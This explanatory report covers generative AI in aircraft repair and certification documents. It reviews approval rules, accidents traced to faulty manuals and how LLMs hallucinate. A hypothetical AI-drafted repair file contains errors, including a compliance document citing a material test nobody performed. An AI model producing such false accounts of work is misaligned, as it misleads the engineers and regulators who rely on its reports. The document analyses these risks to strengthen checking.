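# Safety and reliability requirements for generative AI in engineering repair and certification documents

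## Repair and certification documents and who approves them

Repair and certification documents are the instructions, analyses and records that engineers use to keep aircraft safe to fly and to show regulators that they have done so. They include maintenance manuals, drawings for individual repairs, strength calculations and the cards that mechanics fill in and sign as they work. Almost everyone in the process relies on documents that someone else wrote.

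Engineers and suppliers have begun to use generative AI, software that produces new text, to find, draft and check these documents. This can save a lot of time, but a mechanic may apply a wrong figure exactly as written, and if the text covers a whole fleet, mechanics will repeat the mistake on every aircraft. There are broadly three views on what to require of AI-written text: that existing approvals and checks are enough, that the AI tool needs its own proof of reliability, or that AI should not write safety content at all. Nuclear operators face a similar choice with their licensing documents.

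All three views depend on how the documents work today, and a single repair shows most of it.

### The dent and the damage report

Suppose a baggage loader hits a parked airliner and leaves a dent 20 cm long and 5 mm deep in the aluminium skin of the fuselage. This is an ordinary kind of accident. The skin is part of the structure and stretches slightly each time the cabin pressure rises, so damage that looks cosmetic can weaken the aircraft.

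A mechanic checks a dent against the structural repair manual, which gives the manufacturer's standard repairs and the amount of damage an airline may leave unrepaired. Suppose the limit at this spot is 3 mm, the dent is deeper than that, and the manual has no repair for it.

A structure may be able to bear more damage than the limit allows, according to *Performance Rules* (2023), a guidance document on airline maintenance manuals from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An airline that wants to fly with damage deeper than the limit must still support its case with engineering data. The European Union has tighter rules on who may judge the damage. Under *21.A.431A Scope*, part of the repair rules of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), only EASA or a design organisation with the right approval may evaluate unrepaired damage that no approved data cover.

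The mechanic or an inspector measures the dent and writes a damage report. The FAA expects the report to describe the damage fully, giving its exact location, type and size, any hidden or adjacent damage, any earlier repairs nearby, and the cause if known. It also asks for the identity of the aircraft or part and, where relevant, its hours or flight cycles. For the dent, hidden damage may matter most, because a cracked frame behind the skin would change the whole repair. The airline's engineers, or a contractor acting for them, then review the report and decide whether they have enough data to proceed.

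### The repair scheme and its justification

Someone at the manufacturer, the airline or an independent engineering firm now has to design a repair that the manual does not contain. A common solution is to cut out the dented metal and rivet a reinforcing plate, called a doubler, over the hole. The repair scheme consists of a drawing with instructions and an analysis showing that the repaired skin is strong enough. The drawing and instructions specify the alloy and thickness of the plate, the size and spacing of the rivets, their distance from the edge, and the protection against corrosion.

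That analysis has to establish whether the structure can carry the largest load required of it (static strength), whether thousands of smaller loads could start a crack (fatigue), and whether inspectors would find such a crack before it became dangerous (damage tolerance). A stiff doubler can pass the static strength check but do badly on the other two, because it draws load into the outermost row of rivets.

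According to EASA, the file for a major repair should include the drawing, the structural justification, the source of the damage report, any correspondence with the aircraft's manufacturer, changes in weight, and effects on the maintenance programme and the flight manual. It should also cover effects on other systems, and EASA gives the example of a repair near a static port, a small opening through which instruments sense outside air pressure.

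Fatigue evaluation is slow, and airlines want grounded aircraft back in service quickly. EASA's guidance allows a repair design to be approved before its fatigue and damage tolerance evaluation is complete, as long as the approval specifies a limited service period. This may mean that the repair has been shown to be safe only for a certain number of flights. The limit may be one line in a long document, and a summary that omitted it would change the meaning of the approval.

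The engineers also have to classify the repair as major or minor, because the classification determines who may approve it. In the United States, a repair is major if doing it badly might appreciably affect structural strength, flight characteristics or other qualities on which safety depends. The federal maintenance rules, in the eCFR's *Part 43—Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, Rebuilding, and Alteration*, give as one example the repair of damage to load-bearing metal skin that exceeds six inches in any direction, so repairing the eight-inch dent is a major repair. The list of examples is incomplete, and the airline has to judge whether a repair not on the list is major.

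EASA's test depends on how much engineering the repair needs. A repair is major if it needs extensive strength or fatigue justification of its own, uses unusual methods, or adds a permanent inspection to the maintenance programme. A doubler on pressurised skin could well require such an inspection. The person who classifies the repair may not have all the original certification data, so EASA accepts a qualitative judgement at first, which a later review can overturn.

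### Approval in the United States

The central US aircraft maintenance regulation is 14 CFR 43.13. Anyone who maintains an aircraft must use the methods in the manufacturer's current maintenance manual or instructions, or other methods acceptable to the FAA. The work must leave the aircraft in a condition at least equal to its original or properly altered condition. An airline's own maintenance manual normally counts as an acceptable set of methods, and the airline can generally revise it without asking the FAA first.

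"Acceptable" is a lower bar than "approved", and a major repair has to clear the higher one. Before the aircraft returns to service, the FAA or someone with its authority must have approved the data that substantiate the repair. For the dent there are several possible signatories:

- an FAA engineer;
- a designated engineering representative (DER), a private individual whom the FAA authorises to approve particular kinds of engineering data;
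- a company with an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which its own staff perform specified functions for the FAA;
- a foreign authority, where an agreement with the United States covers the approval.

The ODA system is based on part 183 of the regulations and on an FAA order that the agency reissued in October 2025, according to the FAA's *Flight Standards Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Guidance* (2026). A DER can perform only the engineering functions listed in their authorisation, so an electrical specialist could not approve the doubler.

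A manufacturer may send the airline a letter of "no technical objection" or describe a repair as "DER approvable". Both can look like approvals, but the FAA treats them only as useful technical information. The airline remains responsible for obtaining approval.

In the same guidance, the FAA clarified that any change to approved data for a major repair ends the approval. If AI software rewrites the doubler drawing and alters one rivet spacing, the result is unapproved data, even if the new spacing would be safe.

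### Approval in Europe

European approval works mainly through organisations. A firm that wants approval for a major repair design must normally hold a design organisation approval, which EASA grants after examining the firm's staff, procedures and internal checks. Anyone may apply for approval of a minor repair.

Several people in a design organisation sign the documents for a repair. Under EASA's *21.A.231 Scope*, the engineer who analyses the doubler produces compliance documents, which show that the repair meets named airworthiness requirements. A compliance verification engineer, who must not have created the data but may work with the person who did, then checks and signs them. Each subject normally has one such engineer, so a structures specialist would sign for the doubler's strength. The organisation's airworthiness office checks that the set of documents is complete and signs it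 for release. If the organisation has the power to approve the repair itself, an authorised signatory gives the approval.

Whether a design firm can approve major repairs depends on the aircraft and the firm's record. A manufacturer can obtain the right to approve major repairs to its own products. Another design firm can obtain it only for repairs that closely resemble ones EASA has already approved for that firm, with the same certification process and a good performance rating. EASA approves other major repairs. Only EASA can approve major repairs to aircraft first certified outside Europe, such as Boeings, although an agreement may let it accept a foreign authority's approval.

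The compliance verification engineer approves the technical content of manuals that EASA must approve, including the flight manual and the mandatory airworthiness limitations. For most other maintenance instructions, EASA considers a lighter procedure sufficient: proofreading, a check that the text agrees with the approved design, a feasibility test of the task where relevant, and a named signatory. So a stress report for one dent can receive more formal verification than the instructions for a maintenance task that mechanics will perform on hundreds of aircraft.

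### The job card, the work and the release

The approved scheme goes to the repairer. In Europe, the design organisation must send all the necessary installation instructions. A planner or technical writer in the maintenance organisation then turns the engineering file into a job card, also called a work card, which divides the task into steps with spaces for signatures. Mechanics usually work from this card rather than directly from the file.

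The rules treat copying maintenance data onto a work card as a safety matter. European maintenance organisations work under Part-145. In the UK version, the Civil Aviation Authority's *145.A.45 Maintenance data* requires the organisation either to transcribe the data accurately onto the card or to refer precisely to the task in the source. The planner may therefore copy the rivet spacing or cite the drawing, but may not approximate the spacing. The organisation may modify maintenance instructions only under its own written procedure, and must show that the standard of work stays equal or improves. This permission does not cover the engineering design of repairs.

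Under the CAA's accompanying guidance, *AMC1 145.A.45(e) Maintenance data*, the card should, where relevant, separate disassembly, the task itself, reassembly and testing, and specify how the organisation will catch errors, for example through an independent inspection. A long job that passes between shifts may need extra cards to show what each person did.

American practice leads to a similar result in a different way. Engineering drawings seldom contain step-by-step instructions, so the FAA expects the airline to write them from the technical data, along with inspection criteria.

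Mechanics then cut the skin, fit the doubler and sign for each stage. If the scheme calls for a crack test around the rivet holes, a specialist inspector does it and signs that part of the work order. In Europe, a different person, a licensed member of the certifying staff, releases the aircraft under the maintenance organisation's approval, according to EASA's *Part-145* questions and answers.

In the United States, the maintenance record must describe the work and give its completion date and the name, signature and certificate number of the person who approved it. The signature approves the aircraft for return to service only for the work described. A supervised helper may rivet a doubler, but supervision does not entitle the helper to perform the inspection after a major repair. Airlines with a continuous maintenance programme keep their records under their own operating rules. According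 to the eCFR, for most other major repairs the person who did the work completes FAA Form 337, gives the owner a signed copy and sends another to the FAA within 48 hours of the aircraft's approval for return to service.

### Instructions, justification and records

The file on the dent is thick by the time the aircraft flies again. Its texts serve three purposes, and the effects of an error differ for each.

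Instructions, which include the repair drawing, the job card and the maintenance manual, set out what to do. If the rivet spacing is 30 mm on the job card but 20 mm on the drawing, a careful mechanic will drill at 30 mm, because the law requires mechanics to follow the card. An inspector who compares the work with the card will find that they match. Only someone who checks the drawing, or who knows from experience that the spacing looks wrong, will notice the mistake. A mistake on this job card affects one aircraft, while the same mistake in the structural repair manual could affect the whole fleet.

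The justification shows why the repair is safe. If the stress engineer used the load for a different section of fuselage, the doubler could be too weak even though the drawing is clear, the card matches it and the workmanship is excellent. Nobody working on the aircraft could see the problem. The FAA notes that manufacturers' service documents typically omit the engineering behind the instructions, which manufacturers treat as proprietary. The error may stay hidden until a crack appears years later, so safety depends heavily on the few people who read the analysis before approval.

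Records show what people found and did, so a false record misleads whoever makes the next decision. EASA gives an example of what a record should contain in its answer about blending, a repair in which a mechanic smooths out damage by removing a little metal. The mechanic should record the dimensions of the damage and of the removed or remaining material, not just that the repair followed the manual. Engineers will need these measurements to decide whether new damage at the same spot is allowable, and auditors will need them to tell whether the original damage was within limits.

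The categories overlap in practice. A completed job card is both an instruction and a record, and a damage report is a record that the justification starts from. If the report records a 5 mm dent as 3 mm deep, nobody will ask for a repair scheme.

### How the AI systems work

A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on very large amounts of text that produces new text one piece at a time. The model calculates how likely each possible next piece is, given everything so far. The software selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training makes the model better at following instructions. Current LLMs can also interpret images such as drawings, and can write and run computer code. Unless developers connect an LLM to a source such as a manual, or a user supplies one, it answers from patterns it learned in training.

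Hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. An LLM might give a dent limit that belongs to another aircraft type, or cite a manual section that does not exist. These errors are hard for an engineer to spot because a wrong answer has the same confident tone and neat formatting as a right one. A hallucinated figure in a repair document would also look plausible. For example, the model has been trained on many rivet spacings and will produce a value that resembles them.

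In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, and an LLM writes an answer from them. The model relies less on memory, and an organisation can update the manual without retraining it. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for the 961-page maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a small training aircraft. The software stores each page as an image, so that it can find diagrams and tables as well as text, and passes the five best matches to a model that writes the answer. Retrieval took about 12 seconds on average and the answer another five, at a cost of less than one US cent. RAG does not eliminate hallucination, and the search may also return the wrong page.

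An extractive system returns passages from the source word for word and writes no text of its own. The page finder that Ha and colleagues built works this way when used alone, and they note that technicians still have to read and interpret the pages themselves. Such a system cannot invent a dent limit, but it can return the limit for the wrong part of the fuselage, or the right table without the warning printed on the next page.

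These systems are appealing because finding information takes so much time. Ha and colleagues cite earlier research in which technicians spent 20 to 40 percent of their time searching for it. In one case, work on a single electrical connector on an Airbus A320 required 62 sections of the maintenance manual and 11 other documents. Some technicians respond by starting work before reading all the instructions, which is a safety problem.

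### Where AI could enter the dent repair

AI could take on at least six tasks in the repair, and the consequences of a mistake vary with the task.

| Task | Use in the dent repair | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Locate the dent limits and any earlier repairs nearby | The system returns the limits for another model of the aircraft |
| Summarising | Condense the damage report and repair history for the stress engineer | The summary omits a crack in the frame behind the dent |
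| Transcribing | Copy steps and figures from the approved scheme to the job card | The card has the wrong rivet spacing |
| Drafting | Write a first version of the scheme or a compliance document | The text cites a test that nobody performed |
| Calculating | Work out rivet loads and crack growth, or write code for the purpose | The calculation uses the wrong load or unit |
| Checking | Compare the job card with the approved drawing | The system misses a discrepancy and the planner looks no further |

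Some of these mistakes are quick to find. A planner can compare a job card with a drawing in minutes because both are at hand. To verify a fatigue calculation, an engineer may have to repeat much of it. To find an omission from a summary, the stress engineer would have to read the full report, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

An airline could also link the tasks, so that one AI system finds the data, performs the calculation, drafts the compliance document and fills in the job card. If the system started from the wrong revision of the manual, the calculation, compliance document and job card would all carry the same error, and an engineer who compared them would find no discrepancy.

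## Accidents and incidents linked to faulty documents

Investigators have linked faulty maintenance and certification documents to several fatal accidents. In each accident, mechanics also skipped steps or inspectors passed bad work. The four cases below each involve a different fault: a wrong drawing, an incomplete instruction, a repair crew that departed from correct instructions, and a safety assessment that fell out of date.

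### Colgan Air flight 9446

On 26 August 2003 a Beech 1900D, a 19-seat airliner with two propeller engines, took off from Hyannis, Massachusetts, on its first flight after maintenance. Less than three minutes later it hit the water nose first, killing the two pilots, who were the only people on board.

The accident involved the elevator trim. Pilots raise or lower an aircraft's nose with the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail. Small tabs on the elevator hold it in position, so the pilots do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the controls. A pilot adjusts the tabs by turning a wheel in the cockpit, which rotates a drum. A cable about 55 feet (17 metres) long wraps around the drum, and its two halves run back towards the tail, one for nose-up and one for nose-down. An electric motor near the tail can also move the tabs.

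The *Factual Report* by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, states that a technician found too much play in the two actuators that move the tabs and replaced them. He left the elevators in place, although the manual required him to remove them. He also did not keep the trim cables under tension, but the manual did not require this. The cable unwound from the drum at the cockpit end, and during a test on 25 August it jammed and kinked. According to *Crossed Cables*, an analysis of the accident by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, Colgan told the NTSB that the manufacturer apparently knew of this problem.

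Two lead technicians installed a new cable that evening. The day shift had already taken out the drum and had left no notes, since neither the airline nor the manual required any. The manual required the technicians to tie a guide wire to the old cable as they pulled it out, to mark the route for the new one. They thought this was unnecessary and marked the topmost pulleys with a "T" instead.

The drawing in the manual wrongly showed the drum turned by 180 degrees, with the nose-up half of the cable leaving the rear of the drum instead of the front. The drum could not be installed backwards because of its shape, but a technician could still wrap the cable around it the wrong way. The cockpit wheel would then move the tabs in the opposite direction from what the pilot wanted.

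Investigators found evidence of this mistake when they measured the recovered pieces against the old cable. The half from the front of the drum had run to the right-hand coupling instead of the left. To make the mistake, the technicians would have had to ignore an arrow marked "FORWARD AS INSTALLED" on the drawing. They would also have had to cross the two halves of the cable on the way to the tail, because the ends had opposite screw threads and each fitted only one coupling.

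### The check that missed the reversal

A test of the finished system should have exposed the error. The manual contained a test for the elevator trim, but the chapter on replacing the cable did not include or mention it. The mechanics made up their own test. They ran the wheel and the electric motor several times while the quality inspector watched, partly from the cockpit and partly from the tail. They reported that the system worked.

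Investigators later deliberately reversed the cable on another Beech 1900. When they turned the wheel towards nose-down, the tabs moved to nose-up. When they used the electric motor, the tabs moved the right way but the wheel turned the wrong way. An observer at the tail who saw only the electric test would have seen nothing wrong. Someone who checked that the tabs moved fully in both directions, but did not compare each movement with the command, could also have passed the aircraft. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2004) similarly explains that a reversed movement could go unnoticed without a detailed procedure.

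The pilots missed another opportunity. The airline's checklist for the first flight of the day included an electric trim test, but the cockpit voice recording contained no sign that the crew did it.

Seconds after take-off, the captain reported "a hot trim" and told the first officer to roll it back. The flight recorder showed that the trim then moved further nose-down, faster than the electric motor could drive it. The crew were almost certainly turning the trim wheel towards nose-up and making the problem worse. Investigators found the wheel at about 6.5 units nose-up and the actuators near full nose-down. By the end, the pilots would have needed to pull with about 250 pounds (113 kilograms) of force to hold the nose up. In a simulator, five of six attempts to fly the aircraft in this condition ended in an uncontrolled descent, and the sixth ended in a crash near the airport.

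### How much the drawing mattered

The Flight Safety Foundation's *Misrigged Elevator-trim Cable Cited in Raytheon Beech 1900 Loss-of-control Accident* (2005) reported that the NTSB gave the probable cause as the improper replacement of the cable and the inadequate check afterwards. The NTSB listed the drawing and the crew's failure to follow the checklists as the two lesser factors. Its own maintenance investigator later disputed the official cause in Aviation Lessons Unlearned's *Aircraft Accidents and Lessons Unlearned IV*, so this ranking is open to question.

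There is a good case for the NTSB's order. The technicians said they had consulted the manual and that the drawing had not confused them. The written steps beside it were correct. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Raytheon Aircraft Company Beech Models 1900, 1900C, and 1900D Airplanes* (2003), a mechanic who followed those steps and noted the orientation of the old parts would have installed the cable properly. The drawing had also been in the manual since 1984, and the manufacturer knew of no earlier problem with it.

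But the technicians' statement is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who trusts a clear but wrong drawing has no reason to feel confused. The other safeguard, the orientation of the old parts, was hard to use that night because the day shift had already removed the drum. Mechanics on other aircraft may have avoided the error for 19 years by copying the orientation of the parts they had just removed instead of relying on the drawing.

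### One drawing in every manual

Within about six weeks, the FAA issued its airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition. It covered every Beech 1900, 1900C and 1900D. Two manuals contained the error. The manual for the older models used the same figure for the aileron trim drum and the elevator trim drum. The figure was correct for the aileron trim, which helps keep the wings level, but wrong for the elevator trim. A reviewer who checked it against the aileron drum would have found it accurate.

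Operators only had to mark the old figure in pen, insert a new one, and add a test of the elevator trim after any work on that system. In *Elevator Trim System* (2003), Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority ordered the same change to the figure. One manufacturer's error had reached operators in Australia, and each copy of the manual needed correcting.

Correcting a manual does not prevent a fault if the mechanic skips the new step. On 16 October 2003, one day after the FAA's directive took effect, the crew of another Beech 1900 at Albany, New York, could not raise the nose on take-off and stopped safely on the runway. The trade publication AIN (2007) reported that the trim wheel was at neutral but the trim itself was fully nose-down. The NTSB found that the mechanic had not done the test the directive required, which would have revealed the fault.

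A drawing of the 1900C's forward rudder-trim cable was also misleading. After installing the cable, an operator found on the ground that the rudder tab moved in the opposite direction to the command. The manufacturer, Raytheon, then warned operators that an illustration showed the ends of the cable in the wrong position, according to AIN (2007). The mistake was much like the one on the Colgan aircraft, but the outcome was different because someone compared the movement of the tab with the command.

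### Air Midwest flight 5481

Air Midwest flight 5481, also a Beech 1900D, crashed seven months before the Colgan accident. It pitched up out of control after take-off from Charlotte, North Carolina, on 8 January 2003, and all 21 people on board died. The aircraft's manual had a different weakness from the one in the Colgan case.

On the night of 6 January a mechanic found that the elevator control cables were too slack and tightened them, accidentally limiting the elevator's downward travel to about 7 degrees, roughly half of what it should have been. The aircraft was also tail-heavy, well beyond its certified limit. The NTSB concluded that neither problem alone would have caused the crash.

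The aircraft had made nine flights without trouble since the maintenance, but they were poor evidence that the work had been done correctly. It had carried fewer passengers on those flights and its weight was further forward, so the pilots did not need the missing elevator travel. The FAA later warned operators that restricted travel could remain undetected until the aircraft's loading required full use of the elevator.

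The manual had a long procedure for setting up the whole elevator control system but none for adjusting cable tension alone. The mechanic chose the steps he thought he needed and skipped nine that applied. One of them was to calibrate the flight data recorder, which required moving the elevator to 14 degrees nose-down. He could not have moved it that far, so he would probably have discovered the fault. He thought the calibration was unnecessary, and the inspector believed the aircraft had no such recorder.

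Airline and manufacturer officials told the NTSB that they expected mechanics to perform the entire procedure whenever the tension was out of limits, but neither the manual nor the airline's work card made this explicit. Three of the steps did not apply to this aircraft, including two for an autopilot it did not have, so a mechanic already had to decide which steps to skip. The work card referred to a whole chapter of the manual rather than to the section with the tension graph. To use the graph, the mechanic needed the cable's temperature, but the documents did not explain how or where to measure it. The NTSB got different temperatures with different methods.

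The inspector was also training the mechanic, who was doing the task for the first time. The inspector knew that the mechanic was skipping some steps, but thought the manufacturer had never meant people to follow them all. The second check was not independent because both men misread the manual in the same way. The contributing factors listed by the NTSB included the airline's maintenance procedures and documentation, the inspector's failure to find the fault, and weak oversight by the airline and the FAA.

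A reviewer could have compared every sentence of this procedure with the aircraft's design and found no mistake. The procedure lacked a warning that mechanics must not adjust only the tension, and a reviewer would have to know how mechanics use the page to notice the omission. Similarly, reviewers who compare AI-written text with its source will find a wrong number much more easily than the absence of a warning that the source also lacks.

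The NTSB wanted a full test of movement after maintenance on any flight system whose failure could be catastrophic. Such a test is better than more proofreading because it checks the aircraft itself and does not depend on the text being right. According to Aerossurance, the FAA took 12 years to answer the recommendation that manufacturers add these tests to existing manuals, and its answer covered only future certifications. The NTSB classified that response as unacceptable in 2017.

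### Japan Airlines flight 123

The repair instructions were sound in the deadliest of these accidents. On 12 August 1985, a Boeing 747 on a domestic flight from Tokyo lost most of its vertical tail and all its hydraulic power. It crashed into a mountain about half an hour later, killing 520 of the 524 people on board.

The cause went back to June 1978, when the aircraft's tail struck the runway at Osaka. A Boeing team replaced the lower half of the rear pressure bulkhead, the dome that closes off the pressurised cabin. An inspection then showed that some rivets were too close to the edge of the metal. Engineers designed a single splice plate to join the upper and lower halves, with two rows of rivets carrying the load into the upper half.

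The plate was curved and hard to fit. The repair team cut it in two and installed the pieces separately, according to the FAA's accident review, *Boeing 747-SR100*. This left only one row of rivets to carry the load. Japanese investigators estimated that the joint had about 70 percent of the strength of a correct repair. Sealant filled the gap between the pieces, so the joint looked exactly as it did in the drawing from either side.

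The aircraft made about 6,500 more flights over seven years. Each rise in cabin pressure loaded the single row of rivets, and small cracks grew from hole to hole until the bulkhead burst. Maintenance inspections did not find the cracks. An inspector with the correct drawing would have seen a joint that seemed to match it.

The airline's schedule of structural inspections also relied on an outdated assumption, that crews would use the lower of two cabin pressure settings, which was intended for short flights at low altitude. The airline regularly used the higher one. Investigators estimated that this shortened the life of the bulkhead by only about 6 percent, but nobody would have found the discrepancy by reading the schedule alone.

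This accident shows that documents are not to blame for every failure, because better text would not have stopped the team from cutting the plate. Document writers can learn from what happened next, when the people who planned later inspections did not find out that the repair departed from the drawing. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1987) noted that airworthiness rules set minimum requirements and could not guarantee safety after an inappropriate repair. After the crash, the Japanese authorities told the airline to improve its work cards for structural inspections and to set up long-term monitoring of previously damaged aircraft.

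### The Boeing 737 MAX

Certification documents can also fall behind the design they describe. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty reading from a single sensor activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could move the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS did this repeatedly while the pilots tried to counteract it.

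Boeing originally limited MCAS to moving the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, and only at high speed. During flight testing, the company extended the system to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but the safety assessment did not reflect these changes. Engineers use such an assessment to estimate how dangerous a failure would be and determine how much protection the design needs, such as a second sensor.

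The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers said they did not. They were therefore reviewing an aircraft that differed from the one Boeing was building. The figure of 0.6 degrees was correct when Boeing first recorded it, so a check for copying errors would not have flagged it.

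An AI system that drafts a compliance document from a company's files could easily repeat this failure. If the files contain an old assessment but no record of the design change, the system can accurately reproduce the old figure, and an engineer who checks the draft against the same files will find no discrepancy.

### How mechanics use their manuals

The skipped steps on the two Beech aircraft were not unusual. The NTSB cites a 2002 survey by Chaparro and Groff in which only 18 percent of mechanics thought their organisation's manual described the best way to do a procedure, and about 62 percent had used methods they considered better than the written ones. The NTSB does not give the number of mechanics surveyed, and the percentages measure opinions and habits rather than mistakes in manuals. Even if the 62 percent figure were halved, a large share of maintenance would still depart from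 the manuals.

One reason is that a technician who followed every step as written would be very unlikely to finish on schedule, according to research by Zafiharimalala and colleagues cited by Ha and colleagues. Finding the steps is also hard. In a case from Avers and colleagues, the paper documents for the single Airbus connector mentioned earlier weighed about 6.25 pounds (2.8 kilograms). A keyword search may miss the right page because what one manufacturer calls a "washer" another calls a "spacer". The estimate of search time given earlier appears both in Hobbs and in Avers and colleagues, but these may not be independent findings.

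These habits can also protect an aircraft, because an experienced mechanic who relies on the old part or on memory will not follow a wrong drawing. But the same mechanic may skip a step that would have revealed a fault, as happened at Air Midwest. An AI tool that makes the manual quicker to use could reduce skipped steps, but more people would then act on any errors in the text.

There is much less evidence on how many errors manuals contain. Another FAA-sponsored survey, which the NTSB cited in its correspondence and Aerossurance quotes, found that manufacturers made little use of feedback from mechanics and seldom tested procedures before publishing them. They also had no standards for measuring document quality and did not track errors systematically, which makes it hard to compare AI with human writers.

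### What reports can reveal about AI-written text

People wrote and drew the documents in all four cases, so the accidents are evidence of how errors spread, not of how often AI makes them. Incident databases would be an obvious place to look for AI errors. NASA runs the best known, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, mechanics and others.

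A voluntary report exists only if someone noticed a problem, connected it to the document and reported it. The database does not include the tasks that went well or the errors that nobody noticed, so it cannot be used to calculate an error rate. An absence of reports is also weak evidence that a document is correct. The wrong Beech drawing was in use for 19 years without the manufacturer knowing of any problem.

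A mechanic who receives a job card normally cannot tell whether a planner typed it, copied it or had an LLM draft it, and investigators may not find out either. The NTSB's form for the Colgan accident has boxes for the type of the last inspection and whether the emergency transmitter worked, but none for how the maintenance instructions were written. Aerossurance noted that even after a long investigation with a known faulty drawing, the manufacturer did not explain how it had failed to spot the error itself.

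An airline or manufacturer could fill this gap by keeping the AI's draft, the source passages it used and the changes reviewers made. Without those records, investigators might classify an accident that began with a hallucinated figure as improper maintenance. A low number of reports mentioning AI would then be weak evidence of safety, and an increase might only mean that companies had started labeling documents drafted with AI.

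## The view that existing approval and checking are enough

Supporters of this view would treat text from an LLM like a draft from a contractor or junior engineer. Anyone may write a draft, but a mechanic cannot use it until competent people have checked it and someone with the right authority has approved it. On this view, the industry would have to apply its existing rules properly but would need no new ones for AI.

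### Why the author might not matter

Aviation rules mostly govern the finished document and the people who approve it. A DER who approves the data for the doubler must find that the data meet the regulations, whether the stress engineer worked by hand, used a spreadsheet or adapted an earlier repair.

Authorities already accept documents written by outsiders. According to the *Guide to the development of expositions and operations manuals* (2026) from CASA, Australia's aviation authority, smaller organisations often pay someone else to write the manual that describes how they operate. The organisation remains responsible for the content and later changes. CASA assesses whether the manual contains the information the law requires and whether staff could understand and follow it. An assessor can judge both without knowing who or what produced the text.

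EASA's stricter approach to outside work on compliance documents also supports this view. Some test houses issue their results with Form 8110-3, a formal FAA statement of compliance, but EASA does not let a European design organisation use this form as a finished compliance document. The organisation must establish its own compliance data, and every document it relies on needs a sign-off. If a signed statement from an FAA-approved test house is only an input, so is an LLM's draft.

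The European rules also cover the adoption of new working methods. A design organisation must have written procedures for deciding whether work by partners and subcontractors is acceptable, and an independent function that monitors whether the whole system is adequate. EASA warns in its guidance that changes to the system can create hazards or weaken existing controls, and expects the organisation to manage those risks through a documented process. It lists the introduction of new technologies as an occasion for a safety review. Relying on existing rules would therefore still mean assessing the risks of AI before using it to draft repairs, and a firm that skipped this step would be ignoring EASA's guidance.

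The approval system relies heavily on the people who sign. An approved design organisation can have its compliance documents accepted without further verification, according to EASA's *Design Organisations Approvals*. New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority delegates some design approvals to individuals and restricts what each may approve. According to its *DDH Scope Statements* (2025), these limits are meant to reduce the risk of accidents from unsafe design changes approved by people without enough competence or experience. Under such limits, an electrical specialist who generates a convincing stress report with an LLM still has no authority to approve a structural doubler.

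People also make mistakes. A person made the faulty drawing of the trim drum in the Beech 1900 manual, and the error remained there for 19 years. A rule that applied only to AI would not have caught it, but a better check of the drawing would have, whoever drew it. AI could even improve checking if engineers spend the time it saves them on checking. Delta Air Lines has an AI system that assembles warranty claims for parts. Its head of predictive engineering said that specialists had been spending 80 percent of their time finding information and 20 percent negotiating, and that Delta wants to reverse those shares, according to Aviation Week's *Airlines Mull AI's Potential, Limits For MRO* (2026). This is an aim, not a measured result, and a mistake in a warranty claim loses money but does not endanger lives. Still, a stress engineer who spends less time searching could spend more time checking.

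### Who supports it

Some regulators have given advice consistent with this view. In *AI Considerations*, a presentation to New Zealand's delegated design approvers, Ray (2025) told them to treat AI as "another design tool" within their existing quality system. Ray took their existing obligations and added what AI changes about each one. For example, control of design data would include the origin of anything the AI generated, and verification would still mean a formal, independent check by qualified people.

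Ray also distinguished four roles for AI. As a tool, it carries out specific commands and the person does all the thinking. As an assistant, it offers options or summaries and the person decides. As a collaborator, it contributes reasoning that people rely on. In the fourth role, it makes decisions while a person oversees it. The comparison with an ordinary draft works well for the first two roles but less well for the third, because an engineer who relies on the AI's reasoning is no longer checking all of it.

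Companies that support the present system often have a commercial interest in it. The Aeronautical Repair Station Association (ARSA) represents repair firms, which would pay much of the cost of new requirements. In ARSA's *the hotline* (2026), John Riggs, an executive at the repair company Chromalloy and ARSA's 2025 president, argued that advanced technologies are tools for people and depend on human intelligence to keep aviation safe. He also praised regulatory language that gives firms flexibility in how they show compliance. Riggs was not enthusiastic about AI, and mocked the idea at a recent FAA and EASA conference that it could solve every problem.

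ARSA takes the same position on digital records. A bill introduced in Congress in May 2026 would direct the FAA to accept major repair forms directly from companies' software. ARSA's Brett Levanto pointed out that the repair station would still have to classify the repair, complete the right record, supply and submit copies as required, and keep its own. The bill concerns electronic forms rather than AI, but it shows how a rule can allow new software without changing who is responsible.

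Software vendors also tend to describe their products as assistants. The description may be honest, but it leaves the customer's engineers responsible for errors and may let the vendor avoid having to prove that its software is reliable.

### A draft with six mistakes

The case for existing checks depends on what they can find. Suppose an engineer gives an LLM the damage report, the structural repair manual and some earlier repair files, and asks for a complete set of documents for the dent. The result looks professional but contains six mistakes:

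- The job card gives a rivet spacing of 30 mm, while the drawing gives 20 mm.
- The strength analysis uses the load for a different section of the fuselage.
- A compliance document cites a material test that nobody performed.
- The instructions omit the number of flights after which the repair needs further evaluation.
- The distance from the rivets to the edge of the plate comes from an old revision of the repair manual.
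- One step puts a rivet where a frame blocks the tool.

An engineer could make any of these six mistakes without AI. The checks below all predate LLMs, and most catch at least one of the mistakes.

### Independent verification against the source

European law requires a design organisation to have an independent function that verifies its demonstration of compliance. For the doubler, a structures specialist would start with the damage report, fuselage drawings, load data and current repair manual rather than the AI's summary of them. The specialist would trace each figure in the draft to its source and confirm that the source applies to this aircraft and this part of the skin. The specialist would then check the calculation, either by repeating it or by comparing its result with one from a different method, and finally look for anything missing from the draft.

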